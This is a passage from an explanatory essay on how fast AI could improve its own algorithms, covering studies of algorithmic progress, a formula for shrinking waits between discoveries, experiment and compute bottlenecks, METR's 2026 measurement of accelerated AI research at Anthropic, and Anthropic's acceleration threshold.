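Kruel's conclusion concerns how quickly an AI could find much better algorithms for itself, so it helps to know how long people have taken to find better AI algorithms. Researchers measure improvements in AI methods by *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the computing power, its gain is 10.

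In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared 230 language models of different dates and sizes. They estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, not counting faster chips. About 105 improvements of 10% each would produce that gain, but so would two improvements of about 148-fold each. Many small improvements would suggest that the search had steady guidance, while two large ones would suggest that it depended on rare finds.

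### A few large ideas or many small ones

The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the obvious candidate for a large idea. Nearly all current language models use this network design. Many earlier ones used a design called the LSTM, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer brought about a 7-fold gain. Because gains multiply, they compared the logarithm of this gain with that of the total 20,000-fold gain, and log 7 / log 20,000 is about 20%. On this estimate, the transformer equalled nearly two years of ordinary progress, and other improvements supplied the remaining 80% of the total.

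Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different answer by running experiments. They trained small transformers with and without later improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most of the improvements saved less than half. Together with the switch from the LSTM, they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so some of them evidently did the same job.

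Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to about 76, which was still 290 times smaller than 22,000. Larger scales accounted for most of that difference. They trained both designs at several sizes, found that the transformer's advantage grew with size, and extended the trend to the largest training runs of 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (by logarithm) |
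|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between network size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

These figures depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while leading models in 2023 had hundreds of billions. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, might explain part of the difference. The older estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that it could be about ten times too high, because newer models tend to be larger as well as better designed. An error of that size would account for the whole difference. They also quote a figure of 60 from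 Ho's research for the transformer, instead of 7, which would double its share to about 41%.

The experiments are better evidence about individual changes than comparisons of historical models, because those models differ in many ways at once. They suggest that past progress came from one very large improvement and many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues think future progress may similarly depend more on new designs than on refinements. This resembles Kruel's view that conceptual revolutions are rare.

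But a large improvement need not be an unknown unknown. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more computing power to spend most of it on larger networks. Two years later, a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and found that data should grow as fast as the network (second row of the table). The DeepMind team used careful measurement to correct a wrong answer to a question that researchers had already asked.

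The transformer is a harder case. Its main component, attention, had been in use since 2014 as an addition to networks like the LSTM. In 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" removed the part that read word by word and built the network around attention. Its designers were working on translation, which had standard tests, and their model beat the previous best scores. So the evaluator and the components already existed, and people knew that the old design's main drawback was slow training, caused by reading one word at a time. This fits the open-answer reading, but it doesn't mean the discovery was easy. Attention had been available for about three years before anyone built a leading translation system without the older part.

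### Improvements that show only at large scale

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so someone who had tested both designs only on small problems would have greatly underestimated the transformer. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They estimated the ratio at about 77 at the scale of 2017.

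In a worse case, a better algorithm could perform worse at small scale. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the existing one in a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, but its relative efficiency rises tenfold with every thousandfold increase in size. At 10²² operations, roughly the scale of 2023, it would be 50 times as efficient. A searcher who tested it only at the smaller size would reject it, which makes this a deceptive problem like the one that trapped the robots in the maze.

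A second test at 10¹⁷ operations would help a great deal, because the new design would already be slightly ahead and the trend would be visible long before the large payoff. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper trend with very small networks. A searcher can use the trend as a guide without knowing why one design scales better than another.

Reading trends this way has limits. An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the prediction by a factor of four over a millionfold increase in computing power. And if an algorithm does nothing useful until it reaches a certain size, there is no trend to follow before then.

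Growth in computing power can also make it look as if researchers keep finding new ideas when they aren't. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers that share one design, each trained with more computing power than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as a simpler kind of transformer, so by that comparison the yearly gain is zero.

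According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computing power for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If much of the measured algorithmic progress came from using the same ideas at larger scale, past trends overstate what an AI could gain by inventing algorithms on fixed hardware. An AI trying to improve itself within a week would be limited to fixed hardware, because it could not enlarge its data centres in that time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold in all, less than the 32-fold gain that better chips would have brought over ten years.

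Independent confirmation is scarce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both as the fall in computing power needed for a given capability and as the rise in capability from a given amount of computing power. It could not examine whether progress depends on scale because it lacked data on enough models of different sizes.

### The searchlight condition as a formula

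Kruel's fifth premise was that a searcher's reach would not grow as fast as the distance between discoveries. Let *g* be the factor by which each discovery multiplies the speed of search, and *h* the factor by which the next discovery is more difficult. If the first discovery takes a time *T*, the *n*th takes

*T*ₙ = *T* × (*h*/*g*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *h* is smaller than *g*, the waits shrink, and all of them add up to *T* / (1 − *h*/*g*). With a first wait of one year, *g* = 2 and *h* = 1.5, each wait is three-quarters as long as the one before: 12 months, then 9, then just under 7. The whole series adds up to four years. With *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, each wait is 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the fifth takes about five years and the first ten take about 113 years in total. If *g* and *h* are equal, discoveries arrive once a year indefinitely.

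The four-year sum covers an infinite number of discoveries, which is impossible. At some point the waits between discoveries would stop shrinking, limited by the best possible algorithm or the time it takes to run a test. The formula is useful for showing the direction and speed of the process.

Progress can also accelerate without a sudden takeoff. In the first example, the wait first falls below a week at the fifteenth discovery, after more than three years and eleven months. Yudkowsky's forecast of a jump within weeks could describe only the end of that process. If the first wait were a month instead of a year, however, the whole sequence would take four months.

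Economists and AI forecasters usually express the same condition in terms of the *returns to research*, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs *h* = 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency lets twice as many run at once, so *g* = 2. The waits between doublings therefore shrink if *r* is greater than 1.

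Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated in 2025 that *r* probably lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. The table shows the formula's results for these values, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns *r* | Difficulty factor *h* | Wait for the fifth doubling | Sum of all waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 64 years | no limit |
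| 1 | 2 | 1 year | no limit |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | about 8 months | about 9 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 | about 7 weeks | about 2.5 years |

The range covers almost everything Kruel and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Davidson and Houlden thought that once AI could fully automate AI research, there was about a 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year and about a 20% chance of at least ten. Even ten years' progress in one year is much slower than a decade's progress in a week, which would require research to go about 520 times as fast.

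David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the waits would keep shrinking. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that progress in any complex task meets bottlenecks, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement in performance, for example at chess. He also places the burden of proof on those who predict runaway growth, because their claim is unusual.

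One of his main pieces of evidence comes from Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that *h* is greater than 1. But chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so the effort per doubling rose by only about 15% each time. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, an *h* of 1.15 would have produced an explosion. Better chips did not add to the research workforce in this way, so companies had to hire more people.

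So Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but this has to be weighed against how much each improvement adds to an AI's ability to do research. The history of human research provides little evidence about the size of that gain, though his point about bottlenecks is directly relevant to it.

### Ranking combinations of known ideas

The formula treats search speed as a single number. In their 2018 paper *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl tried to explain what determines that speed. In their model, new ideas are combinations of old ones, and AI helps by predicting which combinations are worth testing.

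A researcher who has access to *K* ideas can form *Z* = 2^*K* combinations, since each idea is either in or out. Thirty ideas give about a billion. The number of discoveries per researcher is proportional to

(*Z*^θ − 1) / θ,

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the researcher can pick out the useful combinations. As θ approaches 0, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of *Z*, and a researcher gets almost no benefit from the enormous number of possibilities.

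| Ideas | Combinations | Discoveries if θ = 0 | Discoveries if θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10⁹ | 21 | 70 |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 42 | 630 |

(The discoveries are in arbitrary units.) Doubling the number of ideas doubles the number of discoveries without good prediction, but increases it ninefold with modestly better prediction. The model therefore contradicts Kruel's intuition that a larger space of possibilities must make discovery depend more on luck. Agrawal and colleagues also let AI raise *K* by helping a researcher find relevant work in a literature too large to read.

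All this speeds up search only among combinations that someone could already list, because the model starts with a stock of ideas and treats every discovery as a subset of that stock. In 2016 someone could have listed attention without the LSTM, but before 2014 no list of network components would have included attention in its modern form. Discoveries join the stock and become ingredients for later ones, so the list grows, but it never includes an idea that isn't a combination of earlier ideas. The model also takes the predictor's accuracy, θ, as given. Whether AI can achieve a high θ for unfamiliar kinds of algorithm is close to what Kruel and his critics disagreed about.

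In a later paper the same economists also modelled the testing. An innovator ranks possible designs by predicted chance of success, tests them from the top, and stops when one works or the next is not worth the cost of testing. Better predictions shorten the search, but the economists warn that the gain may be wasted without more capacity to run tests.

Suppose one of 1,000 combinations works and a laboratory can test one a week. Finding it by testing in random order would take almost ten years on average. If AI could reliably rank the working combination in the top twenty, the average would fall to about ten weeks. Producing the rankings a thousand times faster would not speed up discovery any further, because the laboratory could still run only 52 tests a year, enough for about five such discoveries.

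### What better thinking can get from an experiment

Experiments limit any research whose outcome the researcher cannot work out beforehand. If nothing a searcher knows determines whether a new training method will work on a large model, it has to try the method or something similar, however intelligent it is. This supports Kruel's sixth premise, that intelligence alone cannot remove the effort of running trials.

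Intelligence can still reduce that cost. A research group can run more experiments, learn more from each one, or choose more informative ones, and the effects multiply. Doubling all three makes research eight times as productive, even if only running more experiments needs extra equipment.

Choosing experiments well depends on what researchers call *taste*, a sense of which ones are likely to be worth running. People acquire it mostly by practice in one field, and some of it goes out of date as the field changes. An AI can learn some taste from papers and laboratory notes, but these leave out much of what researchers learn from failures. However, thousands of copies of an AI could share the result of every experiment, giving them more experience than any person could gather in a lifetime. They could also spend far longer discussing what to try next.

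The gain from choosing better ideas to test has an upper limit, though. If one idea in a hundred works, a researcher with average judgement makes one discovery per hundred tests, and one with perfect judgement makes a hundred. Beyond that, better choices can help only by finding more valuable ideas. Parallel work is limited by how many tests depend on earlier results. A thousand agents can run a thousand independent tests at once, but ten week-long tests that each depend on the one before still take ten weeks.

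In AI research the main limit on experiments is computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a simple model of how it combines with labour:

progress in software ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Doubling the labour while computing power stays the same makes progress about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. This can reverse the result of the searchlight formula. In the first example, each discovery doubled the speed of search and made the next discovery 1.5 times as hard, so the waits summed to four years. If each discovery doubles only the labour, *g* is 1.46 instead of 2. This is slightly less than *h*, which is 1.5, so each wait is about 2% longer than the last. In practice, better algorithms also reduce the computing power some experiments need, which would raise *g*.

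The exponents are rough assumptions, and direct evidence about them conflicts. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. In one version of their analysis, the two were fairly good substitutes. In another, which accounted for the need for useful experiments to grow along with the largest models, extra researchers helped little without extra computing power. The second version fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the largest improvements show their full value only at large scale.

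Other evidence suggests that many useful experiments are small. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each. About half could have been developed with no more computing power than it took to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. But this counts all innovations equally, and the half that needed more may have contributed most of the gain.

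Labour can have bottlenecks of its own. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the researcher can get at most twice as much done, unless AI also speeds up the other half.

### A measured speed-up

Until recently, most of this debate relied on growth models and on research done by people. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which gives figures from a company whose AI systems already do much of the work. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, staffing and computing power.

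METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
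|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also based its overall judgement on other evidence. Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster.

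The speed-up surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis is the part most relevant to the searchlight condition.

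Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes were more important in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, but companies also use computing power for experiments, which is a separate quantity.

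Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. He counts that increase separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and research computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

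If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth having, AI was also a cause of that part of the speed-up. But Kruel's argument still requires separating AI's direct contribution from that of the extra computing power, because an AI that needs new hardware for each step cannot improve itself within hours.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the amount of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses three steps to estimate how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

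1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training computing power. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they supplied two-thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Research also needs experiments. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
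3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed to keep going rises over time. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10.

Anthropic employees informally report about a 12-fold speed-up from internal models, close to Cotra's guess. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each step has a wide margin of error and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. If Tadepalli is right about extra computing power for experiments, the required increase in labour is also much smaller.

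Cotra's third step is a modern version of Kruel's fifth premise. She accepts that discoveries get harder as they accumulate, and infers that because progress has kept its pace, AI's help must have grown fast enough to compensate. She thinks this could compound very quickly, since each better model would speed up the researchers again, and that a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year.

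The extrapolation assumes that *g* stays ahead of *h*. One year at twice the old pace is evidence that search speed has recently grown faster than difficulty, partly because of people and more computing power, but it doesn't show whether the pace will double again or level off. A one-time increase in research speed, such as from automating most of the coding, would at first look the same as the start of an explosion.

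### Why "well-specified" matters

Benchmarks consist mostly of well-specified tasks, which have a clear answer or a test for success, so METR's figure describes progress on questions that people have already posed and can mark. These tasks fall under the open-answer reading, where the haystack argument was already weakest. A doubled pace of progress on them does not show that models are improving twice as fast at noticing which question to ask, or at deciding when a line of research has failed. According to Bot Mutiny, METR is uncertain how its figures relate to broader abilities in the real world, and scores on many of Anthropic's benchmarks are close to the maximum.

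However, the phrase describes the tests the models take, not the research that improved them. Raising a benchmark score may take a new idea, such as the transformer, whose success showed up on a translation benchmark. So the figure does not show that all the underlying research was routine.

There is a little evidence about whether AI can do the research itself. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Similarly, models failed to match a recent human training method in a test by Epoch AI. People still seem to supply most of the direction, while AI greatly speeds up the work that follows. AI can speed up research in this way without finding unknown unknowns, and the speedup could become very large if most progress comes from pursuing known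 questions faster.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has a safety policy with a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its latest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to doing. The second is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate, with these conditions:

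- The baseline is both the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a version of the filing from eight days earlier, the company had said only that it might do so soon.

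The measurements had been close to the threshold for some time. Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said the models of mid-July could plausibly have crossed the threshold already, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

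There is a good reason to include expectations in a safety rule, because a benchmark can show that research has accelerated only after the research has produced a model. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that it did not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement for judging whether the waits between discoveries will keep shrinking. Under the third condition, Anthropic's announcement implies that it thinks further acceleration is likely. Anthropic does not say in the filing how much acceleration it expects, from which models or by when.
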